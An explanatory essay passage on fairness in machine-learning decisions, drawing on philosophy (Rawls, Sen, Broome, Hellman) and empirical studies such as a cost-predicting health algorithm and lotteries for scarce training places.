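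Rawls also distributes *primary goods*, such as rights, opportunities and income, not predictive accuracy. A group may even benefit from a high error rate if the errors are undeserved approvals. Leben and Buijsman answer this objection by replacing error rates with estimates of welfare, which requires deciding what should count as an advantage. The error rate is a reasonable substitute for welfare where every error clearly harms the person concerned, as in the hospital example.

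A different problem remains even if each system distributes something valuable. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, argues that satisfying the principle in every system does not guarantee that society as a whole satisfies it. Here is a simple case, with benefits in points:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lender, unequal policy | 10 | 3 |
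| Lender, equal policy | 4 | 4 |
| Employer, unequal policy | 3 | 10 |
| Employer, equal policy | 4 | 4 |

The lender and the employer each raise the minimum from 3 to 4 by choosing the equal policy, and each group ends up with 8 points in total. If both had chosen the unequal policy, each group would have had 13. Paseau and Saunders (2015) point out more generally in *Fairness and Aggregation* that two unfair distributions can cancel out, and two fair ones can add up to an unfair result.

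The example depends on a different group being worse off in each system. If Group B also got the 3 points at the employer, the unequal policies would give the groups 20 and 6, and the equal policies would still give them 8 each. Raising the minimum in each system would then be the right choice. The objection is therefore weaker where the same people lose out in credit, housing and work than where different people lose out in each. Finding out which is the case requires data from many institutions, which no single developer has. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to Franke, suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a basic income may do more than adjusting individual systems. A government can do all of these, but a developer can only adjust systems.

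Finally, the worst-off group in the data may not be the worst-off in society. Minimax training helps the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict. In a lender's records, this might be entrepreneurs with irregular incomes, who are richer than salaried cleaners whose repayments are easy to predict. Similarly, in Heidari and colleagues' experiment with crime predictions, the mostly white communities were usually the "disadvantaged" group under the made-up utilities.

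Buijsman criticises minimax fairness for this reason, and also for comparing groups with one another instead of looking at absolute welfare. The second criticism fits the definition he quotes, which forbids a model to make more systematic errors for one group than for others, but not Diana and colleagues' objective, which never rewards making a better-served group worse off. The first criticism applies to both. He recommends monitoring people of low socio-economic status as a separate group, and in medicine he would judge fairness by the welfare of the poorest people rather than the sickest. A developer could follow this advice by capping the error rate for poor patients, but would need to know which patients are poor. The cap would also do nothing for people who are too poor to see a doctor and so never appear in the hospital's data.

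## Choosing what to predict and what to distribute

A hospital that caps the error rate for every group has chosen correct diagnoses as the benefit to distribute fairly. If it had counted treatments, recoveries or years of healthy life instead, it might have chosen a different model. In a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", the economist Amartya Sen asked people who favour equality to say what they want to equalise. Developers answer his question, often without noticing, when they choose a target for the model to predict and again when they choose a measure of benefit for judging whether the results are fair.

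### Resources, welfare and capabilities

*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) distinguishes a theory of justice's *measure*, the kind of benefit it concerns, from its *rule* for distributing that benefit. Minimax training is a rule, and a developer can apply it to error rates, incomes or any other numerical quantity.

Philosophers have mostly defended one of three measures. *Resources* are things people can possess or use, such as money and, in Rawls's theory, rights and opportunities. *Welfare* usually means happiness or the satisfaction of preferences. *Capabilities*, the measure Sen proposed, are what a person is really able to do and be, such as getting to work or being well fed.

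Suppose a city gives free train tickets to two neighbours, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and the station has only stairs. The neighbours have equal resources, but only one of them can travel. A survey of their welfare might also miss the difference if the wheelchair user has got used to staying at home and says he is happy. A capability measure would register it because it assesses whether each of them can make the journey.

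Lundgard argues that most fairness measures in machine learning share the weakness of resource measures. Approvals and accuracy are easy to count and compare, but they are only means to what people want. For example, a hiring platform might send online tests to equal shares of disabled and non-disabled candidates. Many blind people use screen readers, which turn on-screen text into speech or braille. If the test does not work with a screen reader, or has a time limit set for mouse users, a blind candidate has no real chance of passing it, and sending blind candidates more tests would not help.

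A defender of resources could suggest compensating disabled people with a larger share. Lundgard replies that extra resources may not help when an employer refuses to change the software, and that compensation can imply that disabled people are pitiable, which was also Anderson's complaint about luck egalitarianism. A better defence of resources is that anyone can check how many tests each group received, whereas finding out what people are able to do takes a lot of private information and makes comparisons less clear. The platform could meet much of the criticism by counting only tests that the candidate can use, but it would then need to know which tests those are, and this is the kind of information that makes capabilities hard to measure.

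Lundgard describes a process for collecting it:

1. The people affected choose the capabilities that matter for the system.
2. They choose indicators for each one, such as ratings or written testimony.
3. Where it makes sense, the developers convert each indicator to a score from 0 to 1.
4. They combine the scores.
5. They redesign the system until everyone reaches a minimum level, and then raise the minimum.

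For the hiring platform, the indicators might include whether candidates finish the test without reporting a problem and whether they can reach a human recruiter. Ordinary training data contain neither indicator. The platform would also have to find candidates who gave up, since they leave no finished test.

The fourth step can hide the problem the process is meant to find. A blind candidate who scores 0.2 for completing the test and 1 for reaching a recruiter averages 0.6, which would pass a minimum of 0.5 even though the candidate can barely take the test. A separate minimum for each capability would avoid this. Lundgard acknowledges that the process may also be slow and expensive, that participants may disagree, and that people may undervalue capabilities they have never had.

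Even so, asking the people affected can reveal mistakes that no accuracy figure would. Hashimoto and colleagues, who developed minimax training without group labels, tested it on software that suggests the next word as someone types. They wanted the software to work better for speakers of African American English. Lundgard points out that the testers were anonymous online workers, whom the researchers asked to write as if they spoke the dialect. The test could not show whether actual speakers would welcome better suggestions or find it insulting for a phone to imitate them.

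### A health programme that predicted cost

The choice of target can do harm even when everyone agrees on a system's purpose. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs. The patients it identified could join a programme offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The researchers had rare access to the algorithm's inputs, outputs and the target its makers had chosen.

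Obermeyer and colleagues examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance data, excluding race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with patients' actual costs and with how ill the patients were.

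The scores were close to calibrated for cost. At the median score, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But the scores were badly calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and other measurements also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

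The two findings fit together because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore have underestimated how ill Black patients were. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes for the gap, including transport problems, inflexible jobs, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

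To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used illnesses from the year the algorithm was trying to predict, so we should not expect a real model to do as well.

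They also trained three new models that differed only in their target. These are the results for the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent:

| Target | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

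Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. The group chosen this way also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending. Doctors' discretion had a much smaller effect. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9 percent.

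When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess to 7,758, a cut of 84 percent. The researchers, unpaid, then began working with the manufacturer to bring the improvement into a later version. NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study, reported that the researchers were also offering free help to remove bias from other health algorithms. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, eight of the largest American health insurers declined to comment, and the study did not name the algorithm. The 84 percent figure measures a change in predictions, not how many more Black patients received help or whether their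 health improved.

Illness is a better target than cost, but it is still a proxy. People with poor access to care receive fewer diagnoses, so counting recorded conditions may also underestimate their need. Need also differs from benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the sickest patients will gain most from the programme, but a patient with one badly controlled disease may gain more than a patient with five diseases that nurses can do little about.

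Better labels helped here partly because the programme helps people in need. Black patients in the study averaged 1.9 active chronic illnesses and white patients 1.2, so measuring illness accurately directs more help to Black patients. But in pretrial detention, a group whose risk has been raised by past injustice receives more punishment when risk is measured accurately.

### From prediction errors to utilities

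An accurate model with the right target can still lead to unfair results, because the same decision can help one person and harm another. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, therefore judge decisions by their *utility*, a number for how good or bad the result is for the person concerned. In its simplest form, their condition for groups a and b is

E(U | a) = E(U | b)

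where E(U | a) is the average utility in group a. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, use a more general version:

E(V | J = j, a) = E(V | J = j, b)

Here V is the utility of each combination of decision and outcome. J restricts the comparison to people with the same outcome or the same decision, or places no restriction. If V is 1 for everyone who gets a favourable decision and 0 for everyone else, the formula gives demographic parity when J is empty and the two conditions of equalized odds when J is the outcome.

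Suppose a clinic uses a model to decide whom to treat for a disease. Treatment is worth 10 to someone who is ill and, because of side effects, −4 to someone who is healthy. Going untreated is worth 0. Each group has 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 40 | 20 |
| Ill people treated | 36 | 18 |
| Healthy people treated | 4 | 22 |
| Average utility, everyone | 3.44 | 0.92 |
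| Average utility, ill people | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Average utility, healthy people | −0.27 | −1.10 |

The clinic treats 40 percent of each group and 90 percent of the ill people in each, so it satisfies demographic parity and has equal true positive rates. The overall averages differ a lot, but this alone is a weak complaint, since fewer people in Group B need treatment. Healthy people in Group B have a stronger complaint, because they are about four times as likely as those in Group A to suffer the side effects without benefiting. To apply the formula, the clinic must decide which people are comparable, and the result depends on that decision.

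It also requires utilities that can be compared between people. If ill people in Group B cannot afford follow-up care, treatment might be worth only 7 to them, which would lower their average from 9.0 to 6.3. This illustrates the capability theorists' point that people convert the same resource into different benefits. But it is hard to establish that 7 is the right number. People's choices show which options they prefer, but not whether one person's loss is greater than another's. Doubling all of one person's utilities would fit their choices equally well but change the comparison with everyone else.

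A developer can at least check whether a conclusion depends on the exact numbers. For example, the conclusion that healthy people in Group B do worse holds however bad the side effects are, provided they are equally bad in both groups. Heidari and colleagues' crime-prediction experiment, which used made-up utilities, would have failed this check.

### Approximate justice

Most theories of distributive justice concern individuals. The principle that everyone should have enough to eat, for example, gives no obvious reason to compare the average meals of men and women. Hertweck and colleagues argue that group comparisons still matter because no real system achieves its ideal for every individual, and the failures may fall mostly on one group. They call this *structural injustice*, using the term more narrowly than usual. On their account, a developer needs one test of how close the system comes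 to the ideal for individuals, and another of whether its failures fall mostly on one group.

Suppose a teacher's students all deserve a B, but the teacher gives a B to everyone in a large group and a C to everyone in a small one. Most students get the right mark, so the results look nearly fair until someone compares the groups. By contrast, a bank that tosses a coin for each loan treats the groups alike, but its decisions have nothing to do with what each applicant deserves.

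The choice of ideal also determines what to compare. If the ideal is that everyone has enough, Hertweck and colleagues would compare the share of each group that has enough, because a group's average can be high enough even when most of its members have too little. For example, if everyone needs 10 units of food, a group in which 95 people have 9 units and the other five have 50 averages 11.05.

They make a similar criticism of minimax training as Martinez, Diana and their colleagues define it. It protects the group with the worst *average*, so it can ignore very badly-off people in a prosperous group. If the ideal is to help the worst-off individuals, Hertweck and colleagues suggest measuring how the worst-off 5 percent fare, and then checking whether members of each group are equally likely to be among them. The 5 percent cut-off is arbitrary, but it stops a single outlier from deciding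 the result.

This explains what group measures can contribute, but it relies on a second moral principle. A person who cares only about the worst-off individuals has no reason to mind which group they come from. Hertweck and colleagues think such a person should mind, because a group pattern suggests discrimination or unequal opportunity. That is plausible for race or sex but much less plausible for groups that nobody treats differently, so the choice of groups again depends on facts about society. Their account also requires no further inquiry once every individual has what the ideal requires. If the ideal is only that everyone has enough, the well-fed version of the warrior society could satisfy it while the warriors still dominated everyone else.

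### What fairness costs the decision-maker

A bank also has an interest in profit. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of decision rules that cannot be made fairer without reducing profit, or more profitable without reducing fairness. A bank whose rule is not on the frontier could improve fairness or profit without sacrificing the other. This matters in American discrimination cases, where courts may consider whether a company could have met its goals with a less discriminatory alternative.

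Earlier studies usually looked for the frontier within one type of model. Wilms and Heitz characterise it across all possible rules for making yes-or-no decisions from a given set of data. They prove that the best rules compare each person's probability of success, such as the probability of repaying a loan, with a threshold set for that person's group. The frontier depends on the population, the utilities and the chosen measure of fairness, not on how engineers build the system.

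Under some of these rules, a threshold can work as an upper limit, so that the bank accepts people with a lower probability of success and refuses people with a higher one. Suppose the bank has to satisfy predictive parity, and approved applicants in Group A repay more often than those in Group B. The bank can comply by refusing some of Group A's safest applicants and lending to riskier members of that group instead. The refused applicants would have an obvious complaint under formal fairness, but comparing group averages would not reveal it.

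In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) add a *social planner* to the bank and its applicants. The planner judges how the applicants' utilities compare across groups. An egalitarian planner adds up the differences between groups, and a Rawlsian planner looks at the utility of the worst-off group. Gupta and colleagues recommend plotting the trade-offs of each kind of fairness before choosing one, instead of imposing a fairness rule at the start.

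They illustrate this with German credit data. With separate policies for each group, the bank could do well by the Rawlsian standard and keep about 98 percent of its maximum utility. Eliminating the egalitarian gap left it with less than 75 percent. Policies that best balanced accuracy and equal true positive rates were often poor choices once the researchers measured utilities. These percentages come from one dataset and one set of assumptions about what a loan is worth, so they do not show that a bank can generally meet the Rawlsian standard with little loss of utility, but they do show why it should not assume that different fairness rules reduce its utility by similar amounts.

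In the same example, policies that made some decisions at random did better than fixed thresholds by the egalitarian standard. This seems to conflict with Wilms and Heitz's proof that the best rules involve no chance. The results probably differ because Gupta and colleagues compared random policies with rules that accept everyone above a threshold, whereas the proof also allows rules that reject people above an upper limit. A bank might therefore have to choose between making some decisions at random and rejecting its safest applicants, and random decisions may be easier to justify to those applicants.

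### Claims and lotteries

The philosopher John Broome gives a different reason for using chance. He holds that fairness means satisfying people's *claims* in proportion to their strength. A claim is a duty owed to a particular person, which may come from need, merit or desert. If a training course has one place and two people need it almost equally, a utilitarian gives it to whoever would gain slightly more and owes the other person nothing. On Broome's view, the other person also has a claim, and simply overriding it is unfair.

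The philosopher Sune Holm has applied this theory to algorithms. His application suggests that people who favor different fairness measures may agree about what fairness is but disagree about what gives someone a claim. A supporter of equalized odds, for example, can say that the claim to a loan comes from actually being able to repay it.

When a good is divisible, people can receive shares in proportion to their claims. When it is not, Broome recommends a lottery that gives stronger claims a better chance, because a chance is the next best thing to the good itself. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, turn this into a procedure. If cᵢ is the strength of person i's claim, the person's chance in a draw for one place is

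wᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Suppose Maya, Noah and Omar want the one place on the training course, and their claims depend on how likely they are to stay unemployed for a year without it.

| | Strength of claim | Chance in the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.9 | 0.9/2.0 = 45% |
| Noah | 0.6 | 0.6/2.0 = 30% |
| Omar | 0.5 | 0.5/2.0 = 25% |

An ordinary algorithm gives Maya the place every time. If there were two places, Jain and colleagues would draw one winner, recalculate the chances of the other two and draw again. Maya would get a place 79 percent of the time, Noah 65 percent and Omar 56 percent. These chances are closer together than the strengths of their claims, so repeated draws only loosely follow Broome's idea of proportion.

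Broome's theory oddly implies that leaving the place empty would also be fair. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that fairness can be perfect even if nobody receives any of the good. Broome needs another reason, such as the good the course would do, to explain why somebody should get the place. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, criticises Broome for denying that fairness itself requires satisfying claims. His criticism resembles the objection to levelling down, since leaving the place empty treats three people equally by helping none of them.

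Another objection is that nobody can calculate how strong a claim is. Jain and colleagues reply that every method of allocation has to measure something uncertain. But a weighted lottery requires more precise measurement than a ranking does, because setting Maya's chances requires knowing that her claim is one and a half times as strong as Noah's, not just that it is the strongest.

### What a lottery costs

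The ordinary algorithm has a 90 percent chance of giving the place to someone who would otherwise stay unemployed for a year. The lottery has a 71 percent chance (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5), which is a large loss. If the three claims were 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, the chances would be 62 percent with the algorithm and 60 percent with the lottery. The loss from using a lottery is therefore smallest when claims are close, which is also when a lottery is easiest to defend.

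The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to lotteries where claims differ greatly in strength. If one patient will die without a medicine and another will lose a finger, it would be very unfair for the second to win it in a draw. Jain and colleagues respond with a *partial lottery*. With 100 places, for example, an agency could give 50 to the people with the strongest claims and draw lots for the other 50 among the next 100 people. This deals with Hooker's case but brings back the sharp cut-off that Broome originally objected to. The person ranked 150th has a chance and the person ranked 151st has none, although their claims may be almost equal. Some science funders already award grants partly by lottery, and researchers are still working on how to design such schemes, as in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026).

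Jain and colleagues tested partial lotteries on Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people who had received no assistance, 44 percent of whom stayed unemployed for at least a year. They imagined an agency with enough places in an assistance program for a quarter of them. When the agency gave the places to the people with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment, an average of 63.3 percent went to people who did stay unemployed for at least a year. Drawing lots for half the places among people near the cut-off lowered that figure by only 0.8 percentage points. The loss was small because the models were not very good at telling those people apart.

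Another version bases the lottery on differences between the models' selections. The researchers trained 11 models on different samples of the data, gave places to everyone whom all the models selected, and filled the remaining places by a lottery in which people selected by more models had a better chance. When the models were random forests, the lottery covered 32 percent of the places and the loss was 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for an equally large lottery near the cut-off. The selections of decision trees differed far more, so the lottery covered 74 percent of the places and the loss was 1.4 points.

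Lotteries may matter most when many organisations use similar models. Jain and colleagues cite a report that more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, use the same supplier of hiring tools. If three courses with one place each all rank Maya first, Noah and Omar are rejected everywhere. If each course holds its own weighted lottery instead, the chance of being rejected by all three is 34 percent for Noah and 42 percent for Omar. Maya's chance rises from zero to 17 percent. In one of Jain and colleagues' simulations, a partial lottery lowered expected utility by 2 percent. When there were more than two decision-makers, it reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20 percent.

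Jain and colleagues do not recommend lotteries for criminal justice. A defendant's claim to a correct verdict does not compete with anyone else's, so a court has no scarce good to share out.

A lottery depends on the choice of target as much as a ranking does. Suppose two equally ill patients want one place in the health programme, and the original algorithm predicts costs of $8,000 for the white patient and $6,200 for the Black patient. A ranking by predicted cost always gives the place to the white patient. A lottery weighted by predicted cost gives the Black patient a 44 percent chance. That is much better than none, but each patient should have a 50 percent chance, and more randomness would not correct the mistake in measuring their claims.

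## Correcting for past injustice, and what the law allows

Predicting illness instead of cost helped Black patients because they were sicker than their medical bills suggested. A better target would not help the hungry applicants in the warrior society, who really are weaker. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) discusses such cases, where accurate data record the effects of an injustice. If a child leaves an underfunded school with poor skills, an accurate test will show poor skills. Someone then has to decide whether a model should correct for the school's effect.

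### The duty not to compound injustice

Hellman argues that everyone who makes decisions about other people has a moral reason not to *compound* an earlier injustice. On her account, a decision compounds an injustice when the decision-maker takes the injustice or its immediate effects as a reason for acting, and the action adds to the harm.

Hellman's main example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Abused women are more likely than others to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices risk accurately will charge Amy more, and she loses money because she was abused. In a second example, an employer turns down Aliyah because she lacks skills that her underfunded school never taught her. Hellman thinks the employer bears some responsibility for extending the harm, even though it cares about the skills and not about the school.

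Replacing a feature affected by injustice with other features may not help. Suppose a lender knows that job discrimination has lowered Darnell's income, so it trains a model on credit history, health and marital status instead of income. The same discrimination may have damaged his credit, his health and his chances of marrying.

Other reasons can outweigh the duty to avoid compounding injustice. Hellman thinks, for example, that someone may leave an abusive partner even if the partner was once a victim of abuse. An insurer that ignored abuse when setting prices might lose customers to competitors that took it into account, so she suggests that a law may have to bind them all. In hiring and lending, she accepts that the duty may help only applicants who fall just short. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017), she discusses a legal precedent for the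 idea, a 1969 case in which a federal appeals court stopped a company from using a seniority system that effectively kept Black workers out of its better-paid jobs.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. Suppose a shop chain opens a branch wherever demand is unmet, and in one neighbourhood demand is unmet because thieves have robbed the local shop. The chain makes the robbery's effects worse, but Eidelson thinks it does not wrong the shop's owner. He also imagines a parole board that tests prisoners for a violent personality. Child abuse has made one prisoner more violent, but the board would use the same test in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the board owes this prisoner only what it owes anyone else who is as badly off and as dangerous. He thinks Amy's case feels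 different because an insurer that treats abuse as just another pricing variable seems to accept the abuse.

Eidelson's own argument for correction is forward-looking. He holds that inequality does more damage when it follows race or sex than when it is spread at random. Employers start to use race as a sign of skill, people who expect rejection have less reason to train, and the stereotype becomes self-fulfilling. Segregation concentrates the losses in particular neighbourhoods. Accurate selection sustains this pattern, and imperfect prediction makes it worse. Members of a disadvantaged group who would succeed tend to look less like past successes, so choosing the "best bets" leaves out more of them than perfect foresight would.

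Hellman answers that she and Eidelson may just have different intuitions, but their theories also support different policies. Eidelson mentions a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice. Rejecting her would compound very little injustice, so Hellman's duty gives an employer little reason to favour her. Eidelson's theory could still give a reason to hire her, because doing so might weaken a racial pattern. His argument also depends on a policy's results, so if a bank relaxes its mortgage criteria and many of the new Black borrowers lose their homes, it may support the stricter criteria.

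### Algorithmic reparation

Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Reparation* that correcting for past injustice should replace fairness as the goal. They say most fairness methods suffer from "algorithmic idealism", because these methods assume a meritocracy and try to neutralise differences between groups. They would instead direct resources to people who have long been denied them by institutions, and pay attention to people disadvantaged in several ways at once, such as Black women.

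One example from Davis and colleagues is a recruitment tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. Amazon removed applicants' social identity from consideration but trained the tool on ten years of its own hiring, which had favored men. The tool marked down degrees from women's colleges, and when Amazon tried to fix it, new proxies for gender emerged. Amazon eventually abandoned the tool. Davis and colleagues would make gender a main variable, so that the tool would raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants and might lower scores for stereotypical signs of white masculinity. If that is unacceptable, they think Amazon should not use machine learning to hire. In criminal justice, they suggest that Black defendants should need a higher score than others to count as high risk.

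Reparations traditionally require an identifiable wrongdoer and victim. Davis and colleagues drop this condition because the harms that concern them come from many institutions. But identifying the wrongdoer and victim also helped determine how much was owed. A court can estimate the wages an employer withheld from a woman, but Amazon cannot work out from the history of sexism in technology how many points to add to a woman's score. Philosophers disagree even about what "reparations" means, as Zhang (2023) notes in *Redress and worldmaking*, an article on housing justice. Davis and Williams (2026) have since developed the case for repair and redress at book length in *The Injustice of Fairness*.

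### Trusting the data or presuming equality

How large a correction should be depends partly on how much of the recorded gap between two groups is real. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the *construct space*, the qualities that a decision should depend on, from the *observed space*, the features that are recorded. A college might care about applicants' perseverance but have only their answers to a questionnaire.

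The college needs an assumption to get from one to the other. It can assume that *what you see is what you get*, meaning that the records are close to the truth, or that *we're all equal*, meaning that the relevant qualities are distributed in nearly the same way in every group. People assume equality for two reasons. Some believe that the groups are alike and the records are wrong. Others accept that the groups differ but think the college should ignore differences outside people's control, which is the argument about effort and circumstance again.

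Friedler and colleagues define a fair decision as one that treats similar people similarly:

if d(x, y) ≤ ε, then D(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′

Here d measures how much two people x and y differ in the relevant qualities, D measures how much the decisions about them differ, and ε and ε′ are small limits. If applicants' records closely reflect those qualities, a college can meet this condition by giving similar decisions to people with similar records. Even then, yes-or-no decisions can violate it, because two almost identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

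If the groups are equal in ability, the college can avoid discrimination by giving them the same distribution of decisions. But if it wrongly assumes they are equal, it will reject some members of the better-performing group in favour of less able members of the other, which Friedler and colleagues count as discrimination against the first group. If the college wrongly trusts the records, it will reject people whose ability the records understate.

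In 2020, when the pandemic prevented pupils in England from sitting their A-levels, the exam regulator used an algorithm that adjusted grades to match each school's earlier results. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell describe in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* how this limited the grades of strong pupils at weaker schools, who were disproportionately poor or from ethnic minorities. After a public outcry, pupils received the grades their teachers had predicted. This removed the limit on individual pupils' grades but did not address the differences between schools.

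Training data alone cannot show which assumption is right, since nobody can observe the construct space. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) stresses this point in its critique of the model. Other evidence can help. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college entrance test, work differently for African American students. A college could also choose a position between the two assumptions, attributing, say, a third of a score gap to the test. Evidence about the test can help show whether the records are accurate, but it cannot settle whether applicants should be disadvantaged by a real difference that they did not cause.

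### Changing the data, the cut-off or the target

A developer who decides to correct for a gap can begin with the training data. *Reweighting* makes some past cases count for more than others. A common formula gives each record the weight

w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

Suppose a company once considered 500 men and 500 women, and hired 300 of the men and 100 of the women.

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
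|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 300 | 0.67 | 200 |
| Men rejected | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Women hired | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Women rejected | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |

In the weighted data, the company hired 40 percent of each group. *Relabelling* reaches the same rates by changing the records. The developer marks 100 women who narrowly missed out as hired, and 100 men who only just succeeded as rejected. Relabelling makes sense if the old decisions were biased, but less sense for loan repayments, where it would mean recording some defaults as repayments.

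Neither method guarantees equal results for new applicants. The model may still use features that separate men from women, and the new applicants may differ from the old ones. Developers therefore have to test a reweighted model on new cases, as Amsterdam did with a model for checking welfare applications.

Another option is to leave the scores unchanged and give each group its own cut-off. Eidelson cites an argument by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors that a decision-maker who cares about the make-up of the selected group should keep the most accurate predictor and change how it uses the predictions. Separate cut-offs preserve the ranking within each group and let everyone see the size of the adjustment in points. The argument assumes that the algorithm predicts the right outcome. If the hospital's algorithm predicts cost, lowering the cut-off for Black patients will admit more of them, but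 the algorithm will still rank them by cost.

A developer can also make demographic parity the target, either during training or by choosing cut-offs that produce equal selection rates across groups. Parity doesn't determine which members of each group are selected, so a careless lender could satisfy it by choosing creditworthy applicants from one group and random applicants from the other. A lender could also satisfy it by levelling down, which means approving fewer people from the favoured group without approving more from the other.

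Correction can be based on how well off each person is at the start, instead of on group membership. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (Boehmer and Kreisel, 2026) proposes a procedure in which only the worst-off people choose at first, and others join once those already choosing have caught up with them. Suppose three people start with 0, 2 and 3 points, and an agency has four vouchers worth one point each. The first person takes two vouchers and reaches 2. The first and second people then take one each, and all three end with 3. To use the procedure, the agency must know people's starting positions and be able to compare them. The procedure would help a poor applicant from any group, but would not necessarily weaken the racial patterns that concern Eidelson.

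### Who gains and who loses

Suppose a lender can make 1,000 loans and receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. Its scores give each applicant's chance of repaying, and they are accurate for both groups.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in Group A | Applicants in Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 100 |
| 80% | 200 | 200 |
| 70% | 200 | 200 |
| 60% | 100 | 500 |

With a single cut-off at 80 percent, Group A receives 700 loans and Group B receives 300. The lender can achieve demographic parity by setting the cut-off at 90 percent for Group A and 70 percent for Group B.

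| | One cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to Group A | 700 | 500 |
| Loans to Group B | 300 | 500 |
| Defaults in Group A | 90 | 50 |
| Defaults in Group B | 50 | 110 |
| All defaults | 140 | 160 |

The change moves 200 loans from people in Group A who have an 80 percent chance of repaying to people in Group B who have a 70 percent chance. Of the people who lose loans, 160 would have repaid. Of the people who gain them, 140 repay and 60 default, and the loan may leave those 60 worse off. The lender has 20 more defaults. The 500 applicants in Group B with the lowest scores get no loans under either policy.

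These results change if the scores understate Group B's chances of repaying. If the new borrowers in Group B really have an 80 percent chance, the exchange causes no extra defaults. If their chance is higher still, separate cut-offs are more accurate than a single one.

If the scores are accurate, the 200 people who lose their loans have a serious complaint. Each of them is more likely to repay than the person who replaces them, and they may have done nothing to hold Group B back. The policy treats them differently because of their group, which formal fairness forbids. Society as a whole may owe something to Group B, but the policy places much of the burden on these 200 people.

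The rejected applicants in Group B can answer that the single cut-off is not neutral either. If discrimination lowered their incomes, a policy based on income disadvantages them a second time. Wachter and colleagues quote President Lyndon Johnson, who said in a 1965 speech that one cannot free a person "hobbled by chains", bring him to the starting line and call the race fair. On this view, Group A's extra loans under the single cut-off were partly a benefit of the earlier injustice, even though the borrowers did not commit it.

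That answer supports helping Group B, but not necessarily by changing the cut-off. Eidelson notes that someone who gives priority to the worst-off might prefer to spend the money on the people in greatest need, who rarely have the borderline qualifications to benefit from this kind of correction. In the example, they are probably among the bottom 500. A tax-funded programme could help them and spread the cost over everyone. Separate cut-offs are easier to defend where such a programme is unlikely, where the scores probably understate one group, or where the pattern itself does great harm.

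### Measures that preserve bias and measures that can change it

Wachter and colleagues introduced the test that separates *bias-preserving* fairness measures, which a perfect predictor always satisfies, from *bias-transforming* ones, which it can fail. A predictor can satisfy bias-preserving measures while reproducing whatever inequality the target contains. The risk tool that never errs, for example, met equalized odds and predictive parity, which are bias-preserving, but not demographic parity, which is bias-transforming.

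| Measure | Type |
|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Bias-preserving |
| Equal false positive rates | Bias-preserving |
| Equal false negative rates | Bias-preserving |
| Predictive parity | Bias-preserving |
| Calibration | Bias-preserving |
| Demographic parity | Bias-transforming |
| Conditional demographic parity | Bias-transforming |

They applied the test to 20 measures from a 2018 review and found that 13 were bias-preserving. By the same reasoning, minimax training on error rates is bias-preserving, because a perfect predictor makes no errors in any group. Counterfactual fairness is bias-transforming, because a perfect predictor violates it whenever a different race or sex would have changed the person's outcome.

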